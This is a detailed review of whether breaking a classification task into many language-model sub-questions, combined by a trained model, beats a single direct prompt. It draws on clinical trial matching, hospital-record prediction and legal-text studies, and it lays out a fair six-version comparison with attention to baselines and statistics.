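| Does not make own decisions | 3 | 2 / 28 | 1 / 1 |
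| Heart attack in past six months | 8 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 1 |
| Does not speak English | 13 | 12 / 65 | 10 / 0 |
| Rarer outcome at the ECtHR | 75 | 21 / 28 | 0 / 0 |
| Unfair clause | 109 | 43 / 91 | 2 / 0 |

ICE-T clearly improved on the direct question for heart attacks, finding as many patients with far fewer false alarms. On unfair terms, it missed 107 of 109 unfair clauses, so it is an improvement only if missing them matters little. A consumer lawyer would probably prefer the direct question, since reading 134 flagged sentences to find 43 unfair ones is quicker than reading all 964.

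Across the five non-clinical tasks, the question set had a slightly lower average macro-F1 than the direct prompt, at 0.541 versus 0.567 with GPT-3.5 and 0.637 versus 0.673 with GPT-4. A combiner trained to give more weight to the rare label might have done better with the same answers.

### The clinical gains

The clinical results are much stronger. With GPT-4, the paper reports an average macro-F1 of 0.560 for the direct question and 0.803 for ICE-T, but these averages match its individual scores only if the ECtHR task is counted as clinical. For the 12 clinical tasks alone, the average rises from 0.554 to 0.831, an increase that always giving the same answer could not produce.

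But the direct question was a weak baseline. GPT-4 answered it correctly in 65.7% of the clinical cases, whereas always choosing the most common label would have been right in 74.5%. GPT-4 did worse than that strategy on eight of the 12 tasks.

*Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano and colleagues, 2024) shows that a direct prompt can do much better on the same 86 patients. The researchers gave GPT-4 one note at a time, with definitions of all 13 criteria. GPT-4 wrote a short rationale for each criterion and then judged whether the patient met it. A fixed rule, rather than a trained combiner, combined the judgments from each patient's notes. For most criteria, the patient counted as meeting the criterion if any note led to "met".

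The table gives the number of correct decisions out of 86. The last column comes from Wornow and colleagues' results, and the two before it come from ICE-T's results with GPT-4.

| Criterion | Common label | Direct question | ICE-T | Direct prompt with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal surgery | 56 | 69 | 76 | 69 |
| Advanced coronary disease | 45 | 68 | 78 | 75 |
| Alcohol abuse | 83 | 68 | 83 | 83 |
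| Aspirin to prevent heart attack | 68 | 74 | 77 | 74 |
| High creatinine | 62 | 42 | 75 | 78 |
| Dietary supplements | 44 | 42 | 70 | 78 |
| Drug abuse | 83 | 71 | 84 | 85 |
| Speaks English | 73 | 20 | 83 | 84 |
| HbA1c in range | 51 | 45 | 81 | 80 |
| Major diabetes complication | 43 | 49 | 76 | 78 |
| Makes own decisions | 83 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| Recent heart attack | 78 | 73 | 82 | 84 |
| All 12 (out of 1,032) | 769 | 678 | 948 | 951 |

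ICE-T and the direct prompt with written criteria perform almost equally well, at 91.9% and 92.2%, with average macro-F1 scores of 0.831 and 0.840. The percentages differ by three decisions, which is not a meaningful difference, especially as all 12 tasks use the same patients. The two medical experts who labelled the records agreed only moderately (κ = 0.54), so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

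The results aren't fully comparable, because the studies used different versions of GPT-4 and Wornow and colleagues refined their definitions by hand after reading a few labelled training patients for each criterion. The refinement raised GPT-4's score from 0.85 to 0.93 on the competition's own measure, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" over all criteria. Still, it used only a few labelled patients per criterion, while ICE-T used 202.

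Better definitions do not explain all of the difference between the two direct prompts. For HbA1c, the refined definition is identical to the official one, and ICE-T's direct question asks for the same range, yet Wornow and colleagues' prompt was right for 80 patients and ICE-T's for 45. Reading all the notes together lowered Wornow and colleagues' overall score by about three points, and leaving out the written rationale lowered it by about two. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a gap of 35 patients. ICE-T's baseline was oddly poor on this criterion, and the paper doesn't explain why.

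### The English-speaking task

The largest gain in the ICE-T paper was on whether a patient speaks English, where GPT-4's direct answers were right for only 20 of the 86 patients. It correctly classified 12 of the 13 who did not speak English, but only 8 of the 73 who did. The direct question was whether the patient speaks English "according to their medical records", and GPT-4 apparently took this literally, although records seldom mention that a patient speaks English. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, was right for 79 patients.

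The direct question didn't include the competition's default assumption that patients speak English, but the combiner could learn it from the training labels. ICE-T was right for 83 patients, 63 more than the direct question. Answering "yes" for every patient would have been right for 73, so a gain of 53 was possible without reading any records.

The other ten are the non-English speakers that ICE-T correctly excluded. The combiner needed informative answers to exclude them, and the sub-question about requests for an interpreter probably helped. But a direct prompt could use the same information. Wornow and colleagues told GPT-4 to assume that a patient speaks English unless the note explicitly indicates otherwise, and it was right for 84 patients. The task therefore mainly shows that stating the default helps.

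### How much the extra questions add

The ICE-T experiment added four questions and also gave the new system labelled records that the direct question did not have. Another experiment in the paper helps separate the effects of these two changes.

Muric and colleagues generated nine additional questions for each task and had GPT-3.5 answer all ten. They trained random forests on the answers to one randomly chosen question, then two, and so on up to ten, and repeated this 100 times. Average micro-F1 was about 0.76 with one question, 0.80 with four and 0.82 with ten.

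A single question, often less relevant than the direct question, scored 0.76 once a trained classifier interpreted the answer, compared with 0.683 for the direct question without training. That increase is nearly half of the gain reported for GPT-3.5. Asking nine more questions added about six points. Even 0.76 is unimpressive, because always giving the most common label would average at least 0.735 across the 17 tasks.

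That six-point gain is the paper's best evidence for asking more questions, because every forest was trained on the same labels. It probably overstates the gain over a well-used direct question, since the baseline was a question picked at random. The paper does not report a fairer baseline, such as a classifier trained on the direct answer alone.

The researchers also chose the combiner in a way that favours ICE-T. They tuned seven kinds of classifier on the training data, tried them all on the test set and reported the one with the highest micro-F1. If seven combiners were each truly 90% accurate and made unrelated errors, the best of them on 86 patients would look about four points better than it is. The real inflation is probably smaller, because all seven worked from the same answers and would often be wrong about the same patients. None of the seven was a logistic regression, and the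 result tables do not show which one scored highest on each task, so readers cannot tell how easy the chosen combiners were to interpret.

The small test set matters more for some tasks than for others. On major diabetes complications, ICE-T classified 76 patients correctly (88%, 95% confidence interval 80% to 94%) and the direct question 49, a difference that chance doesn't plausibly explain. On aspirin, ICE-T classified only three more patients correctly. For drug abuse, alcohol abuse and medical decisions, the rare group has three patients, so a method that finds two of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 21% to 94%. Spasic and colleagues warn that results for n2c2 criteria with eight or fewer patients in the rare group can't be separated from chance.

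### Questions refined by their mistakes

ICE-T used the first four questions that GPT-4 wrote. Better questions might produce a larger advantage. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) tested this by improving the questions over several rounds. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each task and answered all ten for a document in one call. A logistic regression combined the answers.

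After each round, the program calculated which documents the regression had misclassified, how often each feature was present in each class, and how much accuracy fell when it removed a feature. Claude used this information to keep the most useful features and replace others. The program accepted the new set only if it scored better in cross-validation on the training documents. The search ran for 15 rounds, but nearly all the improvement came in the first few accepted sets.

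The three tasks were sorting news items into four topics, sorting online comments into seven emotions, and predicting whether borrowers with a home equity line of credit were at risk of default. For the credit task, the researchers wrote out the columns of each credit report as text. The table gives the average accuracy over three random splits of 500 cases per task.

| Method | News | Emotions | Credit risk |
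|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 80.0% | 31.3% | 62.3% |
| First set of ten questions | 82.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| Refined set of ten questions | 81.3% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| Direct prompt | 89.7% | 38.7% | 50.7% |

The refined questions averaged 63.8% and the direct prompt 59.7%, but this lead comes entirely from the credit task. On news, the direct prompt scored more than eight points higher. The topics have self-explanatory names such as "Sports" and "Business", so the questions could add little, and reducing each article to ten yes-or-no answers discarded useful information. On emotions, the refined questions led by 2.3 points, but that is only two or three comments in a test split of about 100, and the direct prompt's score varied by more than that between splits.

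On credit risk, the direct prompt was 50.7% accurate on an evenly split test set, which is no better than chance. It put 81% of applicants in the at-risk group, although only half belonged there. Butler and colleagues argue that overall accuracy hid this bias. That seems too strong, since accuracy this low already signals a problem. The scores for each class did help identify the problem, though, by showing that the model wrongly flagged most of the safe borrowers.

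The refined credit questions include whether a borrower's revolving debt burden is above 40 and whether the number of satisfactory trades is below 15. A spreadsheet can answer these without a language model by comparing a column with a number. Claude proposed the thresholds, but a decision tree can find thresholds directly from labelled data. The natural comparison is therefore a logistic regression or a small tree fitted to the original columns, and the study includes neither. Its only comparison without a language model was the regression on words, which treats numbers as text and so doesn't take into account that 41 is close to 42.

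The study therefore supports refining questions with labelled data, at least on two of the three tasks. It doesn't establish that questions beat a direct prompt in general, because only the question sets benefited from labels, as in the ICE-T experiment.

### Stronger models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and the comparison could come out differently with newer models. According to *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), reasoning models have become the standard among high-end commercial models. A reasoning model may already break a direct question into parts, which would leave less for an explicit question set to add. But better models might also answer the sub-questions more accurately, so it is hard to predict which approach would gain more.

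The evidence on this point is thin and indirect. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) examined factual questions that require several steps. Splitting them helped when the model had the necessary facts but failed to combine them. In other cases, the model answered the direct question correctly but got the intermediate facts wrong, even when the researchers supplied the correct steps. Similarly, a model could correctly identify severe heart disease from a patient record but get the individual findings wrong.

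A newer model does not guarantee a better result on the n2c2 records either. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained several open models on the labelled records to judge each criterion directly. The best, Google's MedGemma 27B with passages retrieved for each criterion, reached a micro-F1 of 0.89 on the test patients. The 2019 system of Spasic and colleagues had also scored 0.89, and GPT-4 with refined definitions had scored 0.93. The study didn't test a question set, but it suggests that a hospital should run its own comparison with the model it plans to use.

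### A fair comparison

A hospital can find out what the extra questions contribute by testing six versions on the same records with the same language model.

| Version | Labels used | What its score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Majority label | Only to find the common label | What is possible without reading the records |
| 2. Direct question | None | What the model does with a bare question |
| 3. Direct question with written criteria | None | The effect of definitions, dates and defaults |
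| 4. Direct answer, recalibrated | Training set | The effect of labels on a single answer |
| 5. Question set, equal weights | None | The effect of more questions without fitting |
| 6. Question set, fitted weights | Training set | The result of the full method |

Recalibrating the direct answer means using the training labels to learn how to interpret each answer. Suppose the model answers "unknown" to the English question for 150 of the 202 training patients, and 145 of those 150 speak English. The recalibrated version then treats "unknown" as "yes". There are three possible answers, so the recalibration is a table with three rows.

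The most important comparison is between the fourth and sixth versions, because both learn from the same labels and only one has the extra questions. The third and fifth allow a similar comparison without a training set. The sub-questions need the same definitions and defaults as the direct question, or the hospital will be comparing wordings rather than methods.

The hospital should settle everything, including the question wording, the combiner and the cut-off, before anyone opens the test set. Cross-validation on the training records can choose between a logistic regression and a small tree. If a program searches for questions, it has to repeat the search within each training split, because questions based on the held-out records can make the accuracy estimate too high.

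Each version's report should include accuracy, along with sensitivity and specificity and their confidence intervals. These would have immediately exposed the failure of the unfair-terms combiner, which had a sensitivity of 2% and a specificity of 100%. A combiner trained only for accuracy gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, so the hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will tolerate to find one more rare case, and set the cut-off accordingly.

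All versions classify the same records, so the hospital should count the records on which two versions disagree. On abdominal surgery, ICE-T was right for seven more patients than the direct question. If ICE-T corrected seven of the direct question's mistakes and made no new ones, equally good methods would differ this much by chance only about 1.6% of the time. If it corrected 12 and introduced five, they would do so about 14% of the time. The published averages don't show how many mistakes ICE-T corrected or introduced.

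The number of disagreements also determines how many records the test needs. If two equally accurate versions disagree on a share *d* of *n* records, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about

1.96 × √(*d*/*n*)

If the two versions disagree on 10% of records, the margin is nearly seven points for 86 patients and three points for about 430. A hospital that wants the question set mainly for its traces might accept losing, say, two points of accuracy, but it should set that limit before the test. If the two versions are equally accurate, the hospital would need about 960 labelled records to have an even chance of ruling out a larger loss.

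## Results on clinical records

Published studies on patient records have run only parts of that comparison. Most measure accuracy against labels from doctors or hospital codes. Some also test traceability, meaning whether a person can follow a decision back to the record and find the mistakes in it. A few show the output to clinicians. Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the others, since a doctor may still be unable to tell how the answers affected an accurate system's decision.

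### Matching patients to trials

Each criterion in a trial protocol can be treated as a sub-question. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with TrialGPT, a system that looks for trials a given patient could join. A keyword search first narrows thousands of trials to 500. GPT-4 then receives the patient's description with one trial's inclusion criteria and, in a second call, the description with that trial's exclusion criteria. For each criterion, it writes an explanation, lists the sentences it considers relevant, and then picks a label. The labels for an inclusion criterion are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable", and exclusion criteria have a matching set.

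Three physicians checked 1,015 of these judgements, on 53 patients. GPT-4's label agreed with their consensus 87.3% of the time, compared with 88.7% to 90.0% for the individual physicians. The physicians' scores are raised by the fact that their labels helped set the consensus. But the physicians also graded GPT-4's explanations for the same criteria, and reading those may have shifted their labels towards GPT-4's.

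Some of the errors would not change a decision. On exclusion criteria, GPT-4 tended to confuse "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable". If a man's description does not mention pregnancy, a criterion that excludes pregnant patients could reasonably get any of these labels, and none would exclude him. Of the 26 judgements that the physicians had marked as incorrect, Jin and colleagues attributed eight to failing to infer something the text implied, seven to overlapping definitions of the labels, and four to missing medical knowledge.

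The study also tested part of the trace. The physicians agreed with 90.1% of the sentences GPT-4 listed, and GPT-4 found 87.9% of the sentences they considered relevant. These figures cover only the 405 criteria for which the description contained a relevant sentence. For the other 610, a reviewer has no passage to check and must read the whole text to confirm that it contains nothing relevant. That takes seconds here because the patients are synthetic and their descriptions average 89 words, but a real record can run to more than 20,000 tokens.

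TrialGPT also combines its labels to rank trials, and the researchers compared readable ways of combining them with an unreadable one. The readable scores are simple percentages, such as the share of inclusion criteria that the patient meets. In the unreadable method, GPT-4 reads its own criterion labels and gives the trial an eligibility score between −100 and 100. The table shows precision, which is the share of the ten top-ranked trials that suit the patient, and AUROC, which is used here for picking out trials that the patient cannot join. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has 1.

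| Score for each trial | Precision in the top ten | AUROC for ruling out trials |
|---|---|---|
| Best older model, without criterion labels | 0.428 | 0.618 |
| Share of exclusion criteria that apply | 0.372 | 0.648 |
| Share of inclusion criteria not met | 0.456 | 0.665 |
| Share of inclusion criteria met | 0.565 | 0.677 |
| GPT-4's eligibility score | 0.672 | 0.790 |
| Percentages and GPT-4's scores together | 0.669 | 0.798 |

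GPT-4's score is clearly better, but it gives up the most transparent part of the method. A patient could check every criterion label and still not know why one trial scored 60 and another 20. The percentages are also a weak baseline, because Jin and colleagues deliberately kept them simple. Meeting one exclusion criterion out of twenty changes the percentage by only five points, even though it bars the patient from the trial. A written rule would treat it as decisive, and a logistic regression could weigh all the percentages together. The main comparison includes neither, so it remains unknown how much performance a readable combiner would lose in this task.

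### Real patients and missing information

In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, Claessens, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe PANCR-AI, a study of 85 real patients with advanced pancreatic cancer at their cancer centre in Lorraine. The study used reports written for the meetings at which specialists plan treatment. The researchers paired each patient with every suitable trial open at the time, which gave 341 pairs across 12 trials. Two oncologists judged each pair criterion by criterion without seeing each other's answers, and a third settled disagreements. Three language models then did the same task from the same reports.

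The oncologists found 180 pairs eligible and 161 ineligible. The false positive and false negative columns seem to be swapped in the published table, so the counts below match the stated sensitivity and specificity instead.

| Model | Eligible pairs accepted (of 180) | Ineligible pairs rejected (of 161) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 151 | 148 | 87.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 150 | 149 | 87.7% |
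| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 166 | 149 | 92.4% |

Always answering "eligible" would be right for only 53% of pairs, so these are real gains. The smallest model did best. Claessens and colleagues suggest that its training on French text helped. This is plausible because the reports are in French, but hard to be sure of with 85 patients from one centre.

These results depend on how the researchers handled missing information. If a report did not settle a criterion, the oncologists and the models were to assume whatever kept the patient eligible. The researchers had also removed criteria that the reports never cover, such as consent and life expectancy, which left about 59 of 127 inclusion criteria and 120 of 151 exclusion criteria, according to their figures for each trial. "Eligible" therefore means that nothing in a short report rules the patient out, and a nurse would still have to check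 the criteria it doesn't settle.

This default also helps explain why decisions based on so many criteria are so often right. Each pair involved about 15 criteria on average. If all of them must hold and errors are independent, each answer must be right about 98.8% of the time to accept 84% of eligible pairs. At TrialGPT's accuracy of 87.3%, only 13% of eligible pairs would pass. The difference in accuracy probably comes largely from the task, since TrialGPT had to distinguish four labels and PANCR-AI only had to notice definite obstacles.

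The PANCR-AI rule seems right for a first screening, because a false rejection is harder to discover than a false acceptance. But it can hide gaps that Dameron and colleagues' system would have listed under "potentially eligible". A hospital could use the rule and still mark in the trace every criterion that passed only because the report didn't mention it.

The models in PANCR-AI disagreed with the oncologists more often on longer criteria, even after the researchers adjusted for other features of the criteria. They also did poorly at judging whether a past illness still mattered or a recent one had resolved. Splitting a long criterion into single facts might help with the first problem, but the second requires a clearer rule about time. PANCR-AI did not compare its criterion-by-criterion answers with a direct question about eligibility, so it does not show whether splitting improved accuracy.

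### Recognising conditions and X-ray findings

An older study, CHiLL, did include a direct question. McInerney and colleagues used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from 2022 that can run on a single graphics card, and combined its answers with logistic regression. They tested this method on four tasks using public hospital data.

Three of the tasks used hospital notes: recognising which conditions a patient had (phenotyping), predicting readmission within 30 days, and predicting death in hospital from notes written in the first 48 hours. For these tasks, the model answered questions about the ten most common diagnosis codes, plus two the researchers added about whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. In the fourth task, the model read chest X-ray reports and answered 105 questions written by a radiologist, such as whether the patient had an enlarged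 heart. The combiner then assigned 12 labels, including pneumonia and fracture.

The table gives the AUROC for each task. Most of the figures are uncertain by 0.02 or 0.03 either way.

| Method | Phenotyping | X-ray reports | Readmission | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.952 | 0.694 | 0.872 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 0.820 | 0.991 | 0.661 | 0.874 |
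| Ten true diagnosis codes | 0.798 | – | 0.645 | 0.697 |
| Question set, probabilities | 0.719 | 0.889 | 0.626 | 0.806 |
| Question set, yes or no | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.719 |
| Direct question | 0.711 | 0.800 | 0.579 | 0.816 |

The question set did worse than BERT and the large word-count model on every task. It did slightly better than a word-count model limited to 100 words, but the difference was within the margin of error. Probabilities did better than yes-or-no answers by 0.02 to 0.09.

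The question set had a higher AUROC than the direct question on readmission and X-ray reports, and roughly the same AUROC on the other two tasks. As in ICE-T, only the question set learned from labelled records. The comparison is still reasonably fair because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks patients, so recalibrating a single direct answer could not improve it unless that answer tended to rank patients in reverse.

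The phenotyping results for single conditions show two separate problems. None of the ten codes captured stroke well, so even the true codes gave an AUROC of only 0.677. The question set reached 0.709 and the direct question 0.841. Better answers could not have closed that gap, because the set lacked the right question. For heart failure, the true codes gave 0.979, so the questions were good enough, but Flan-T5's answers gave only 0.770. A current model would probably answer much better, which would help with heart failure.

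Adding a question about stroke to the set could fix the problem with stroke, but it would amount to asking the direct question. For phenotyping, a question set therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the condition's definition has several parts, as with the major diabetes complication. To find out only whether a doctor has recorded a stroke, one well-worded question together with a quotation is enough.

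On the X-ray reports, much of the question set's lead came from the label "No Finding". Flan-T5's direct answers for this label tended to be the reverse of the correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.230. Labelled data would have revealed this. With those answers reversed, the question set would still lead by about 0.06 on average over the 12 labels. The question set gained most on vague labels. For "Pleural Other", which covers various problems in the lining of the lungs, it scored 0.804, compared with 0.566 for the direct question. The direct question was better for fractures, pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).

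Results on these reports are weak evidence about diagnosis. The reference labels came from CheXpert, a program that reads the same reports, so methods scored well by matching that program's reading of the text. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the label often appears explicitly in the report. A test of diagnosis would need cases in which a doctor has to infer the disease from separate findings, with a specialist's diagnosis as the reference.

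### Predicting deaths and readmissions

Predicting outcomes is harder because even correct answers to the questions do not determine the outcome. In CHiLL, predicting readmission from the ten true diagnosis codes scored only 0.645, and no method tested there, including BERT, reached 0.70.

The CHiLL results for deaths in hospital look better, but part of the improvement is hard to interpret. Without the two added questions, Flan-T5's yes-or-no answers predicted death about as well as the true codes (0.699 against 0.697), while its probabilities reached 0.752. The probability of a diagnosis should not normally predict death better than the diagnosis itself, so the probabilities may have carried other information about how ill the patient was. The two added questions raised the score to 0.806, but one was whether the condition was life-threatening, which is close to asking whether the patient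 will die.

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *ClinStructor*, asked many more questions, covering a much wider range. They predicted deaths in intensive care from admission notes in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC-IV database. They found the questions in four steps.

1. A language model read 1,000 notes, half of them from patients who later died, and proposed 20 questions for each. It gave every question a short name and an importance score between 0 and 1.
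2. A program grouped the 20,000 proposals by linking any two that had the same wording or the same name.
3. It added up the importance scores within each group and kept the 50 groups with the highest totals.
4. From each of these groups, it kept the wording with the highest total importance.

The language model then answered all 50 questions for every patient, writing "N/A" when the note did not contain the answer. The researchers trained smaller language models to predict death from the 50 questions and answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on the full notes. Both versions learned from the same labels, so this is a better test than most of the comparisons above of how much predictive performance drops when the questions and answers replace the notes.

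Using the answers instead of the full note lowered the best AUROC slightly, from 0.889 to 0.860 with Llama models and from 0.882 to 0.869 with Qwen models. K and colleagues also report that ten questions do almost as well as fifty, but this held only for Llama, which scored 0.849 with ten and 0.854 with fifty. Qwen scored 0.741 with ten questions, 0.849 with twenty and 0.869 with fifty. Qwen may have done worse with ten partly because its question about the primary diagnosis was thirteenth on the list.

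About 40% of the answers from Llama and 50% from Qwen were "N/A", so a typical patient had 25 to 30 usable answers. The final model also received the "N/A" entries and could learn from them, which may improve predictions, since what doctors leave out of an admission note can be informative. But a reader of the trace would have to work out why a missing family history had affected a patient's predicted risk.

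ClinStructor's questions are also much broader than the sub-questions of a typical question set. One is about the patient's medications on admission, and another is about significant past illnesses. The answers can list a dozen drugs, so they preserve far more of the note than a yes or no would, which probably helps explain why accuracy fell only slightly. Because the answers are free text, a lookup table can't convert them into numbers. K and colleagues concede that their system shows which answers the model received but not how each one affected its prediction.

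### The price of an additive trace

The same three researchers addressed this gap in a companion study. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, describe a model called CALM. It reads each question and its answer separately and gives each pair its own score. The total is

z = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_M) / M + b

where M is the number of answers, ℓᵢ is the score for answer i, and b is a constant. The program converts the total into a probability. Each score depends only on its own answer, so a doctor can see how much the answer about kidney disease raised the predicted risk, much as she could with logistic regression. She still cannot see which words within a long answer produced the score.

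CALM also works on sections of a note, such as the medical history or the physical examination. This makes it possible to separate the performance lost by using answers instead of the note from the performance lost by adding up separate scores. The table averages the published results for seven small language models on the same 9,773 test patients, of whom 1,020 died. The second number in each cell is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare. Guessing would score about 0.10.

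| Input | Ordinary trained model | CALM, with separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.865 / 0.505 | 0.854 / 0.473 |
| 50 answers | 0.853 / 0.456 | 0.836 / 0.437 |

Going from the full note to additive answers lowers the AUROC by only about 0.03, but it lowers the second measure from 0.505 to 0.437. Most of that second drop comes from replacing the note with answers, and requiring separate scores lowers the measure by another 0.019. A hospital that has to act on alarms should pay attention to the second measure.

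That last step seems worth taking, because once a system has fifty answers, combining them in a way nobody can follow adds little accuracy. However, the additive form cannot learn that a normal-looking laboratory value is worrying at a particular age. A version of CALM with scores for pairs of inputs addresses this, but on the full notes it did better than plain CALM for some models and settings and worse for others.

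The hospital trial of BC-LLM, the question search that works with halves of the labelled data, is closer to real use. Feng and colleagues worked with a team that already had a model for predicting readmission of heart failure patients. That model used laboratory values and measurements from nursing charts, and had an AUROC of 0.60. BC-LLM added four questions about the discharge notes. Feng and colleagues used data from 1,000 patients to choose and fit the questions, and data from 500 others for testing.

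| Method | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Existing model plus four questions from BC-LLM | 0.64 (0.58–0.70) |
| Questions proposed once, without a search | 0.59 (0.52–0.65) |
| Questions added by studying errors | 0.59 (0.52–0.66) |
| Word counts | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |

The improvement over the existing model may be much smaller than 0.04, though Feng and colleagues call it substantial. The interval for BC-LLM includes 0.60, and their paper gives no interval for the difference between the two models. Even if the 0.64 is accurate, the model ranks a patient who will return above one who won't only 64% of the time. A clear trace does not make such a prediction reliable, and it could give a doctor too much confidence in it.

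The method suits trial eligibility better than risk prediction, and stronger language models will not change this. Correct answers to all the criteria determine whether a patient is eligible, but correct answers about diagnoses leave most of the uncertainty about readmission. A question set can still be useful for risk prediction because it shows which information a prediction was based on, though it does not explain why the patient was readmitted.

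### What clinicians did with the results

The CHiLL study tested traceability with one radiologist, who was also a co-author and had written the questions. The radiologist marked which of the 105 findings should support each of the 12 labels, and the researchers compared these choices with the weights the combiner had learned. An AUROC of 1 would mean that the expected findings always had larger weights than the others. The AUROC averaged 0.67 across the labels and was below 0.5 for two of them. For five of the 12 labels, the finding with the largest weight was one the radiologist had marked. McInerney and colleagues describe the weights as aligning well with clinical expectations, which seems too generous, although the radiologist's list was not meant to be complete.

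The mismatches were useful. Dark areas at the top of the lung suggest pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest. Pneumothorax can cause atelectasis, so this finding should count in favour of the atelectasis label, but its weight was negative. The researchers suspect that radiologists who spot a pneumothorax often do not report the less urgent atelectasis. If so, the weight accurately reflects how radiologists write reports rather than how the two conditions are related. A doctor could not easily discover this in a black-box model.

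In another case, the combiner predicted pulmonary oedema where CheXpert had found none. The radiologist reviewed the findings behind the prediction, reread the report and concluded that the combiner was right. In a third, the model predicted pneumonia correctly even though it counted consolidation, a typical sign of pneumonia, as evidence against it. Someone who looked only at the verdict would have missed that error, which could cause a wrong decision for the next patient. These cases illustrate what a trace can do, but the researchers chose them, so they do not show how often a doctor would find such errors in ordinary work.

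Feng and colleagues asked four clinicians to rate about 25 questions from the different readmission models on a scale from 1 to 3 for clinical relevance to readmission. The clinicians did not know which method had produced each question. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and those from the other methods, including the hospital's existing model, averaged 2.1 or less.

This is a fair blind test of relevance, but the researchers also write that clinicians found BC-LLM much more interpretable and actionable. They base this on comments the clinicians made after learning which method produced which questions. For example, the clinicians said that the notes contained information on substance dependence that the hospital's tables rarely recorded, and that a question about scheduled follow-up appointments pointed to something the hospital could change. These remarks are sensible, but the clinicians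 did not use the answers to check a decision about a patient. The format may also have favoured BC-LLM, because "Does the patient have uncontrolled diabetes?" sounds more relevant than "What is the patient's weight?", regardless of which predicts better.

A relevant question can still be hard to audit. "Complex medical history" appeared in 59% of the question sets that the search produced. Most heart failure patients arguably have such a history, and two doctors could read the same note and disagree about whether it describes one.

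Jin and colleagues ran a small test of TrialGPT in use. Two doctors screened six partly invented patients for six cancer trials. For each of the 36 patient-trial pairs, one doctor saw TrialGPT's output and the other did not. The doctors averaged 33 and 38 seconds per pair with the output and 58 and 65 seconds without it, a saving of about 43% overall. They were right on 35 pairs with it and 33 without it, a difference too small to show that it improved accuracy.

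The apparent time savings in PANCR-AI are far larger but not directly comparable. The oncologists' assessments took 44.7 hours in total and the models' took about three. The oncologists were producing a reference standard, with two people reading every report, while the models' time includes no checking by a doctor. The saving will be smaller if a doctor has to verify the answers. Claessens and colleagues say a prospective test within the hospital's record system is a necessary next step.

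The TrialGPT experiment does not show whether the doctors saved time by checking the cited sentences or by trusting the labels. McInerney and colleagues warn that clinicians may not check an answer even when they easily could. A study could test this by including some answers known to be wrong and showing half of the doctors the full trace and the other half only the verdict. If the trace works as intended, the doctors who see it should catch more errors, even if they take longer.

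## Results on legal documents

A doctor who doubts an answer about kidney damage can usually settle it by reading the record. But two lawyers can agree on what a contract says and still disagree about whether a clause is unfair, because they dispute whether the facts meet the legal criterion. How often this happens and how much a set of questions can help both depend on how the legal rule is structured.

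### Elements, factors and standards

Some legal rules consist of *elements*, all of which must be present, so a single "no" means the rule isn't met, as with the inclusion criteria of a clinical trial. The US Federal Rules of Evidence define hearsay as a statement made out of court that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. If a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, and a party uses this to prove that Tom was in town, Susan's statement is hearsay. But if Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed a bank, and a party uses this only to prove that Arthur knew English, his statement is not hearsay, because it doesn't matter whether Mary robbed a bank.

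Other rules involve *factors*, each of which favours one side without settling the matter. The best-known example in research on AI and law is US trade-secret law, where a company claims that a competitor misused its confidential information. The program HYPO compared such disputes along scales, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret. Its successor, CATO, uses 26 yes-or-no factors, 13 favouring the plaintiff and 13 the defendant (*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, 2021). The plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, for example, and weaker if anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. Each factor has a reason behind it. According to *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), disclosing the information in negotiations counts against the plaintiff because it gave its property away.

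A "no" to a factor question usually favours neither side. For example, a court has little reason to find for a defendant just because he bribed no employee. "Unknown" should normally count as 0, as "no" does, because ICE-T's value of 0.5 would give the plaintiff half the benefit of a bribe even when no one had mentioned one.

The combiner can use weights, but lawyers more often compare the case with earlier ones. Suppose a plaintiff once won because the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement and the plaintiff had security measures, even though the plaintiff had told outsiders about the product. A new plaintiff with the same two factors in her favor and only the disclosure against her should also win. If the defendant can add that the secret was easy to reverse-engineer, the old case no longer settles the new one. This comparison uses all of the winner's factors. A second approach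 allows a subset of them to be enough to decide the case, so the agreement alone might outweigh the disclosure, and the precedent then covers more cases. With either approach, the trace can include the earlier case, which a lawyer can look up and dispute.

*Standards* leave even more open to interpretation. Under EU law, a contract term that the consumer did not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Rules that require "reasonable" care are similar. A question set can cover typical warning signs listed in the EU directive on unfair terms, such as whether a platform may change the terms without a stated reason. But the list is only indicative, so matching it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a clause to be unfair.

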